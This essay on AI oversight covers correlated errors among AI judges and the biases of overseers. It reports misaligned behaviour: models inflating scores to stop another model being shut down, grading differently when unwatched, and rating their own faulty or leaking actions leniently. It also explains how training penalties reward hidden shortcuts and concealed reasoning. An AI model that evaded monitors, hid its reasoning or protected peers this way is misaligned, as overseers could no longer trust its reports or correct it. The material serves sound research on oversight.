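An overseer built on the same model as the system it checks, like OpenAI's code reviewer, may overlook the same faults. The value of a second opinion depends on how many mistakes each makes and whether those mistakes differ.

Two judges' errors are independent if learning that one judge is wrong about an item doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong about it. If they tend to be wrong about the same items, their errors are correlated, which is a separate problem from inaccuracy. Suppose the shop's assistant accepts 100 out of 1,000 false claims, such as a claim that an order is still within the refund period. An overseer that accepts a random 300 of the 1,000 would catch about 70 of the assistant's 100 errors. An overseer that accepts only the same 100 as the assistant would catch none of them, even though it would score much better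 when tested alone.

### A formula for false agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express false agreement, the share of false claims that both judges accept, as

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the share that both would accept if their errors were independent, and the remaining term is the extra share due to correlation. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which divides this extra share by the product of the standard deviations of the two judges' errors. For a judge who is wrong with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

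Suppose the assistant accepts 10% of false claims and the overseer accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the assistant accepts 100, and the overseer catches some of these:

| Error correlation | False agreement | Both accept | Overseer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 5 | 95 |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 22 | 78 |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 29 | 71 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50 | 50 |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the overseer accepts only 50 of the false claims. Within that limit, it can vary tenfold even if each judge's accuracy stays the same.

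The overseer in this example detects 95% of false claims in general, but with a correlation of 0.36 between its errors and the assistant's, it detects only 71% of those that the assistant gets wrong. A detection rate measured on a general set of errors can therefore overstate how well an overseer will catch a particular system's mistakes.

### Model families and internal activations

The correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from five families (lines of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen). Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, which ranged from simple comparisons of numbers to popular misconceptions. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained probes on its activations to tell true claims from false ones.

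Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced false agreement. With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs across families, while false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it this much would lower false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to how often a particular pair will falsely agree.

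Reading activations instead of answers helped more. The models tended to answer yes too often, so the researchers adjusted the threshold to make answers and probes accept equal numbers of claims. False agreement was then 13.3% for answers and 9.1% for probes. Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy. The false agreement expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled examples but gave the models no examples.

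### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing this, by pairing each claim with its complement. For example, 61 can't be both less than 72 and more than 72, so a model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and anyone can establish this without comparing the numbers.

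The share of pairs where this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is a minimum for the rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the test proves 6 of the 10 shared errors.

In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a shared flip. The models' verdicts are as consistent as two correct judgments would be, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. If the shop's assistant and overseer both misread an order date, they will both accept the claim that the refund request arrived in time and reject the claim that it arrived late.

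The test therefore reveals least about models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test proved 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, when a typical pair of models accepted the same claim, it was false 8% to 37% of the time, but the test could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. The test also needs properly matched claims, because if a badly written pair of claims contains two true ones, accepting both is correct but the test counts it as an error.

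### Judges and the models they resemble

A judge that shares a model's mistakes may give that model better marks than it deserves. To test this, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

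Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

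Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether the written answers of 39 models were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Yet the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen model's written answers as correct, and only 67% of the Llama model's. Earlier research had found that models favour their own text, but this bias also extends to other models that make similar mistakes.

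Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* how such a bias can arise without any preference for a particular style. They marked models' multiple-choice answers against a judge's own answers, so a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had chosen it too. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that it had got wrong itself.

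How well an overseer catches errors depends on how often it reaches the same wrong answer as the assistant. If the right refund is £60, the assistant calculates £40 and the overseer calculates £50, the overseer will still object. On one public leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

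More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for whether models came from the same company. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and multiple-choice tests may not reflect how models fail in longer work. But if the trend continues, an overseer will share more of its errors with the system it checks while people come to rely on the overseer more.

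### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether adding more overseers gives a more independent opinion. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli measured how much information the panel provided with a formula from survey research. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, then

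effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges are worth about 1.4 votes, and a panel of any size with this correlation is worth at most 2.6. Panels of ten people, simulated from the same data, were worth four to six votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people to estimate how difficult each item was, and found that shared difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall.

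All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A company that sent the other 681 items to people for review would still let about 29 errors through.

Some of these items were ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people may sometimes have been wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with clearer answers. Several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, were already old when the study appeared.

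Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar problem in a much larger group that included more recent models. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote could have produced the right answer to these problems, because no model had given it. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true figure may be a little lower. Based on correlations between pairs of models, all 67 would have been expected to fail together on only 2.1% to 2.3% of the problems. Testing overseers two at a time can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is.

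Asking one model the same question several times is not a reliable way to check its answer. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its attempts agreed, the answer they agreed on was wrong 48% of the time.

### A judge with a different design

Judges that work in different ways might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The judges assessed material such as essays and chatbot replies against rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The language models were cheaper versions of current models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

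On the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so about 50.3% of the time. For Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. According to the paper, a judge built differently can still make the same errors.

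These shared errors limit what a developer can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap judge handles most cases and passes uncertain ones to a more expensive judge. A cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge only if the cheap one correctly decides some cases that the expensive one would get wrong. With the cheaper language models as the second stage, cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold for passing cases on. But cascades often saved more than half the cost, so they may still be worthwhile.

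Some of the repeated errors may not have been errors. Most of Jev's confident errors on material with several human raters were cases where the raters had disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't mention, and every AI judge would then have missed them for the same reason. A company that wanted its overseer to apply those conventions would still have a problem, but could fix it by writing them down.

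### Using a different model family

The best evidence in favour of using a different model family comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had models check solutions written by themselves, by relatives in the same family and by models from other families. The study covered 37 models and nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. To measure how useful a check was, they calculated

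gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Checking helped least when models checked their own work and most when they checked work from other model families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. In the stronger families, self-checking added almost nothing, perhaps because these models already check themselves while working. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models.

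This study is closer to real oversight than Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, because the checkers judged other models' work instead of a fixed list of claims. But the gain also depends on how many errors there are to catch. A strong model makes fewer mistakes than the average model from another family, and its mistakes are probably harder to spot. This difference could explain some of the apparent benefit of changing families.

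Evidence from newer models suggests a smaller benefit from using a checker from a different model family. Chen measured error correlations among 15 recent models on two sets of questions. The correlations averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on one set, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the other. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

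*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ways a developer could divide two reviews between models. An earlier model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 didn't find significantly fewer, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. The study is small, and Song couldn't verify that all the records of same-model reviews were unedited.

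An overseer from a different family is therefore worth trying when it is equally accurate, but a less accurate one can easily do more harm than good. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. If the new overseer accepts 8% of false claims instead of 5%, false agreement returns to 2.9%, and the overseer also misses more of the errors that the assistant doesn't make.

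### Giving the overseer different evidence

A developer can also keep the same model and change what it looks at. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt office tasks, such as producing reports and spreadsheets from a set of files, ten times each, then used the same model to check the results. On one benchmark, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

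Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the checking model access to the original files, tools for recalculating figures and written advice on common mistakes. They illustrate the method with a company's annual revenue. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million from the final version, but all three say the amount is in dollars. By checking the files, the model can find that the final report replaced the draft and that the currency is euros. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

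Choosing the best of the ten attempts with this method raised scores by 4.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash compared with a single attempt, and it did better than every method that only read the attempts. The same model did the work and checked it, so the gain couldn't have come from another model's knowledge. When the model had access to the files but not the advice and checking procedure, the gain was only about half as large, so evidence helps most when the overseer knows what to look for.

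Evidence from formal proofs depends even less on a model's judgment. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports that independently checking models' proofs caught false claims that the models had judged to be true.

New evidence is not always available, as with the shop's forecast of Christmas demand. A model from another company may not help much in such cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

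Probes also read a model's activations rather than its answers, but they don't supply new facts about the world. If the model has learned something false, its activations may contain the same mistake. This could be one reason Gorbett and colleagues' probes had errors at least as correlated as those in the answers.

### Using a more accurate overseer

Accuracy limits shared errors, because two judges can't both accept more false claims than the better one accepts alone. If an overseer accepts 2% of false claims, it and the assistant can wrongly agree on at most 2% of them, even if the assistant shares every one of the overseer's mistakes. In the example, this overseer would catch at least 80 of the assistant's 100 errors, slightly more than the 78 caught by the less accurate overseer from a different family. That minimum holds even if more capable models have more correlated errors.

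Gorbett and colleagues' results also favour accuracy. They trained a detector on two models' activations to recognise false claims that both models had accepted, but it did worse than more accurate probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones. Combining the two models' activations worked no better than using the better model's alone. Kohli similarly found that the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on the others. A company might therefore get more from one good overseer than from several mediocre ones, if it has enough labelled examples to tell which one is good.

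A developer whose overseen system is already the most capable model available can't choose a more capable model to oversee it. The developer can still make the overseer more accurate by giving it tools and evidence, so improving accuracy and changing the evidence often go together.

Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared error on cases like those the overseer will handle. This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 bad items, an estimate of 2.2% false agreement has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, too large to distinguish it reliably from 2.9%. If 5% of the shop's drafts are bad, people would have to label about 20,000 drafts to find 1,000 bad ones. Planting known errors would be quicker, but the people who plant them may not think of the mistakes that both models tend to miss.

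## Partiality, and systems that adapt to their overseer

An overseer can have all the information it needs to catch a fault and still let it through. Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days, and the assistant promises one on day 45. The overseer has the rule and the order date, but it may judge the draft leniently because the same model wrote it. It may accept the assistant's explanation that the customer had a good reason for the delay. Or the assistant may have learned in training to word late refunds in ways the overseer doesn't flag. A more knowledgeable overseer wouldn't necessarily fix any of these problems.

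### Self-preference

Self-preference means that a model rates its own text above text that human judges consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave an early demonstration with three models. Without special training, all three could tell their own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell accordingly. This suggests that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it as their own.

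Models may also prefer their own text because it is familiar. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites later research in which judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable. A model's own text is predictable to it, and so is text from similar models, which judges also tend to favour. If familiarity is the cause, removing the author's name won't help much, because the wording stays just as predictable.

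Some apparent self-preference is good judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one could correctly prefer its own answer every time. Early studies often couldn't separate such correct preferences from bias. If a model's answers are better in 80 of 100 pairs and it prefers them in 90, only the extra 10 are evidence of bias.

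Tasks with checkable answers make the separation easier. Using such tasks, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that self-preference causes a disproportionate share of a model's mistakes as an evaluator when its own answer is wrong, which is the kind of error an overseer is meant to catch.

### Rating one's own actions

An overseer usually has to approve or reject one action rather than choose between two texts. Khullar and colleagues therefore kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the model rated the action in the same response that contained it, or in answer to a follow-up question. The researchers tested 10 models on writing code and using tools such as email.

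Models tended to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implied that they had taken it. In one test, GPT-5 rated its own fixes for software bugs, and the researchers ran each program's tests to see which fixes worked. When GPT-5 gave the ratings in a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response as the fix. It fell because the ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of working ones.

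In another test, models had followed malicious instructions planted in a project's files and written insecure code. They were five times as likely to approve this code when the conversation presented it as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

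Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation made little difference, and letting it reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias. The bias often disappeared when another model had produced the action, even if the conversation presented it as the judge's own. Claude Sonnet 4 was still about 99% accurate when GPT-5's fixes were presented as its own. An awkwardly worded prompt therefore can't explain the whole effect, but Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes it.

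Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendencies to keep investing in a failing plan because they started it (commitment bias) and to remember past choices as better than they were. The bias is easier to remedy in a model, because a developer can copy the action into a new conversation but can't make a programmer forget writing the code. Developers may still be tempted to use follow-up questions, which are simple to build and can reuse computation from the original task. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unclear.

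### Leniency towards other models

Models may also protect other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, showed some protective behaviour. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a test that closely resembles AI oversight. A model scored another agent's work and wrote a report. Under company policy, any agent scoring below a threshold of 80 or 90 would be shut down. The work deserved a score below the threshold, so an honest report would have led to the agent's shutdown.

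Some models inflated the scores. Fortune (2026) reports that a model sometimes graded accurately when it thought people were watching and changed the scores when it thought they weren't. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, said the prompt didn't mention protecting other models.

The researchers don't know why this happened. According to a second Fortune (2026) article, they say models may imitate the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also mention "something resembling AI solidarity", but the other explanations don't require loyalty among AI systems. A person grading a colleague whose job depended on the result might also be generous.

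In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of telling a judge the consequences of its verdict. Three models judged 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe, first with no information about consequences. They then judged the same answers after reading that the model being judged would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

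The judges usually became more lenient, but only by about 3 percentage points on average, according to the paper. Its detailed results average about 2.7 points on one set of prompts and 0.5 on another. In the largest highlighted case, a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3% of subtly harmful answers instead of 33.1%.

That drop came when the judge read that high scores would lead to release, not that low scores would lead to shutdown, so protecting the other model from punishment can't explain it. The judge might have been helping the other model get released, but the researchers suggest that any mention of high stakes may make judges avoid conflict.

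Some of the leniency came from a higher threshold for flagging answers, not a weaker ability to tell harmful answers from safe ones. When one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, read about retraining, it flagged fewer subtly harmful answers (32.7% instead of 38.7%) and fewer clearly safe ones (7.3% instead of 10.0%). Its sensitivity, calculated with the formula given earlier for human reviewers, stayed at about 1.0. A developer could correct such a shift by changing the threshold, but only after noticing it. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading that reasoning wouldn't have revealed the cause.

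All three judges are open-weight models that were already fairly old, and ordinary overseers aren't usually told that their verdict will shut down another model. It also remains unclear whether a model can fairly audit another from the same company. Hall and Thompson call this one of the main open questions about AI auditing and have begun to study it.

### Adopting the overseen system's account

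An overseer often reads the overseen system's account of its work, such as its reasoning or a closing summary. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "The customer contacted us in time, so a refund is due." If the overseer starts from this sentence, it may check only whether the refund follows from it. It is more likely to check whether the customer did contact the shop in time if it starts from the order record.

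The account also explains the system's aims and gives reasons for each step, usually without the case against them. An overseer with no other version of events may judge the work by the system's assumptions. This may be what happened to METR's analysis agents, which often took on the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Text written to influence an overseer can also have that effect.

Presentation can mislead an AI overseer even when its activations contain the information it needs. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which the worse one looks better. Their verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on the same judges' activations was right 84.6% of the time.

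That comparison favors the probe, because the probe could have learned from its training examples that the better-looking answer in this test is usually wrong. After the researchers removed the influence of features such as length and position, the probe's accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges therefore still had some useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. On two other tasks, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes had no advantage.

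The Greek teachers who corrected only part of a wrong grade made a similar mistake. In both cases, the judge had the evidence, but something else biased the verdict.

### How a penalty can reward hiding a fault

Training creates a different problem because the overseen system can change in response to the overseer. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning:

1. The agent attempts each task many times, in different ways.
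2. The developer gives it a reward for passing the task's tests and subtracts a penalty if an overseer flags a shortcut, such as changing the tests.
3. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well.

The penalty depends on whether the overseer flags a shortcut, not on whether the agent took one. A hidden shortcut that passes the tests therefore earns as much as honest work that passes them. If the shortcut passes more often, it earns more on average. Here are invented figures for a task with a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10, ignoring false alarms:

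| Approach | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Open shortcut | 95% | 90% | 0.5 |
| Hidden shortcut | 95% | 20% | 7.5 |

The penalty makes the open shortcut score lower than honest work, as the developer intended. But the hidden shortcut scores highest, so if the agent tries it, training will tend to reinforce it. The overseer will then flag fewer shortcuts, just as it would if the agent had stopped taking them.

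If *g* is the extra reward that the shortcut earns before penalties, *d* is the chance of a flag and *L* is the penalty, then the shortcut pays when

*d* × *L* < *g*

Here *g* is 3.5, so a shortcut earns more than honest work on average if the overseer flags it less than 35% of the time. This is the rule for deterring misconduct with random audits, stated in reverse, but training can also lower *d* by reinforcing better ways of hiding. A penalty of 50 would reduce the limit to 7%. However, if the overseer also flagged 5% of honest work, the average reward for honesty would fall from 6.0 to 3.5. The limit would then rise to 12%, so shortcuts would be worth taking even if the overseer flagged them more often.

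*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that agents can learn to treat safety rules as obstacles. The same incentives can favour reasoning that justifies a violation, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the overseer, and that improving the overseer doesn't remove the incentive to evade it.

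The argument shows which behaviour the reward favours, but an agent may not learn it. The agent may never find a hidden shortcut, or honest work may succeed often enough that the shortcut brings no advantage. But there is some evidence that models take into account how they are judged. Apollo Research reports a rise during training in "metagaming", reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. This isn't harmful by itself, but a model needs it to get around an overseer deliberately.

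People similarly adapt to how they are measured, as when a school teaches to the test. AI systems can also adapt to a human overseer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that tired users' approvals could create such a feedback loop.

### Google's accidental penalty

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI tested what happens when a developer penalises a model's written reasoning. OpenAI used one model to check another's reasoning for reward hacking and added the verdict to the training reward. Light training pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With enough pressure, the agents learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

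Google later did something similar by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
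| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% figure measures how often certain terms appeared, although it is sometimes described as a fall in openly discussed shortcuts. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all reward hacks, not of all attempts, so they don't show whether the total number of hacks rose or fell. The 26% rise suggests hacking became more common, but it is a rise in features of the solutions, not in confirmed hacks.

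Suppose the 26% rise was from 100 hacks to 126. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, or by 10%. Much of the 61% fall would then have come from the model discussing its hacks more briefly or in different words.

In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This makes the penalty the most likely cause, though this is only one comparison. Reading the reasoning was still useful, since it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

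Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such training can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. If a developer uses the model's reasoning to start training a later model, the later model could also learn to conceal misbehaviour. The article adds that Anthropic's risk report relies little on visible reasoning, which limits how much the accidents weaken its safety claims.

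### Keeping an overseer impartial

The best-supported way to reduce an overseer's leniency is to separate it from the system it oversees. Khullar and colleagues found that having a model judge its actions in a new conversation avoided most of its bias towards them. Changing the instructions to state who had written the code barely affected the ratings. However, a new conversation doesn't change the overseer's knowledge or tastes, so it may still prefer familiar text.

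Developers can withhold information the overseer doesn't need. The shop's overseer has to know the refund rules, but not whether a bad verdict will get the assistant replaced. Gupta and colleagues' results support withholding information about such consequences, although their study didn't include judges used in real products.

Always hiding the overseen system's justification from its overseer is harder to recommend. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour. But OpenAI found that reading the reasoning could catch far more misbehaviour than reading actions and outputs alone. A model weaker than the agent could do this well.

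A developer could get some of both benefits by having one overseer judge the action and its evidence while another also reads the reasoning. If only the second approves, the reasoning may have persuaded it, and the case deserves a closer look. Running two overseers costs more, and both may still approve a well-hidden fault.

Developers can also keep some overseers out of training. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that a developer should train on a model's final output but never on the signals used to detect misbehaviour. Google's incident supports this advice. On its own, the drop in hacking-related terms would have looked like an improvement, but the features of the solutions showed that hacking had probably increased.

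An assistant can end up adapted to an overseer even if that overseer was kept out of its training. If a developer trains 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one this overseer flags least, the choice may favour a version whose faults the overseer misses. The overseer may also miss the same faults as one used in training, so an assistant that learns to get past the training overseer could get past this one too. Occasional checks by people or by a different method would help reveal both problems.

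Planted faults can test whether an overseer is lenient, but only if the test resembles real use. Khullar and colleagues found that an overseer could look almost perfect when tested on other models' actions even if it went easy on its own actions. The shop should therefore include bad drafts the assistant wrote, and show them to the overseer as it would see them in normal work. It would also have to repeat the test after retraining the assistant, because the new version may have learned to make faults the old test doesn't contain.

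## How a check before delivery works

In the shop's email service, a full check before delivery would have four steps:

1. Screen the customer's message, and pass on anything the assistant shouldn't handle, such as a threat of legal action.
2. Have the assistant draft a reply.
3. Judge the draft together with the customer's message. A draft that reads "Yes, that's fine" could be harmless or could promise a £900 refund, depending on what the customer asked.
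4. Release the draft, block it, have a model rewrite it, or escalate the case to an employee.

A rewritten draft has to go through step 3 again, because it may contain a new fault.

### One reply in a classroom

*A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation* (Ul Haq, 2026) proposes a sequence like this for pupils who develop ideas in groups. The assistant may help pupils think, but it must not do the creative work that the teacher has reserved for them. Nobody has yet tested the design as a whole.

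Suppose a group is brainstorming ways to save energy at school and asks for help. The software first screens the message for signs that a pupil is at risk and alerts the teacher if it finds any. It then confirms that the teacher has approved AI help for this activity and loads the approved guidance. A model writes a draft only after these steps.

Suppose the draft suggests holding a school-wide competition and making that the group's main direction. It could pass a check of its form, because it is a short question in the required format. A separate language model then checks whether the draft does work reserved for the pupils. The model should reject it because it gives the group an idea and chooses which idea the group should pursue.

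The software withholds the draft and may let the first model try again. That model receives the general category of the failure but not the judge's detailed reasoning, which makes it harder to reword the draft just enough to pass. The second draft contains a question for the pupils about what kinds of ideas they have listed so far, and the judge accepts it. Before releasing it, the software runs a safety screen and confirms that the group hasn't moved on to another activity. If no draft passes, the pupils get a fixed message or a referral to their teacher.

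The software also withholds a draft when the judge is uncertain. This protects the pupils' work, but pupils would go without help if the judge were often uncertain. Ul Haq therefore wants people to label test replies before any classroom uses the system, to measure how often the judge accepts replies that break the rules and how often it rejects useful help. The teacher approves the rules in advance and doesn't read each reply.

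### Holding a reply or streaming it

Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, which is called streaming. A developer can instead hold the whole reply until the checks finish. OpenAI's Guardrails software holds replies by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. In streaming mode, the checks run while the text appears, and OpenAI warns that users may briefly see unacceptable content before a check stops it.

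A compromise is to hold and check the reply one piece at a time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each piece before sending it, and a faster mode that sends the pieces immediately and scans them in the background. Larger pieces give the overseer more context but make the reader wait longer. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the example for maximum safety uses pieces of 300 tokens, and an example for speed uses 50. The software adds the end of the previous piece to each check so the overseer can recognise a fault that spans two pieces.

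The software must also decide before it releases the piece that completes a fault, because a later detection can't recall text that the reader already has (Frost, 2026, *Withholding the Completing Chunk*). Frost built a filter for fixed text patterns that remembers partial matches, so it doesn't have to reread the whole reply each time. It made the same decision as a full rereading in all 101,653 test cases. However, such a filter can't recognise a forbidden promise that is worded differently.

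*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much delay a language-model filter adds when it checks a reply sentence by sentence. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The last column below assumes that the model writes 40 tokens a second.

| Method | Time added to the whole reply | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply, then check it once | 36 ms | 4.0 seconds |
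| Stop writing after each sentence to check it | 576 ms | 0.3 seconds |
| Check each sentence while writing the next | 36 ms | 0.3 seconds |

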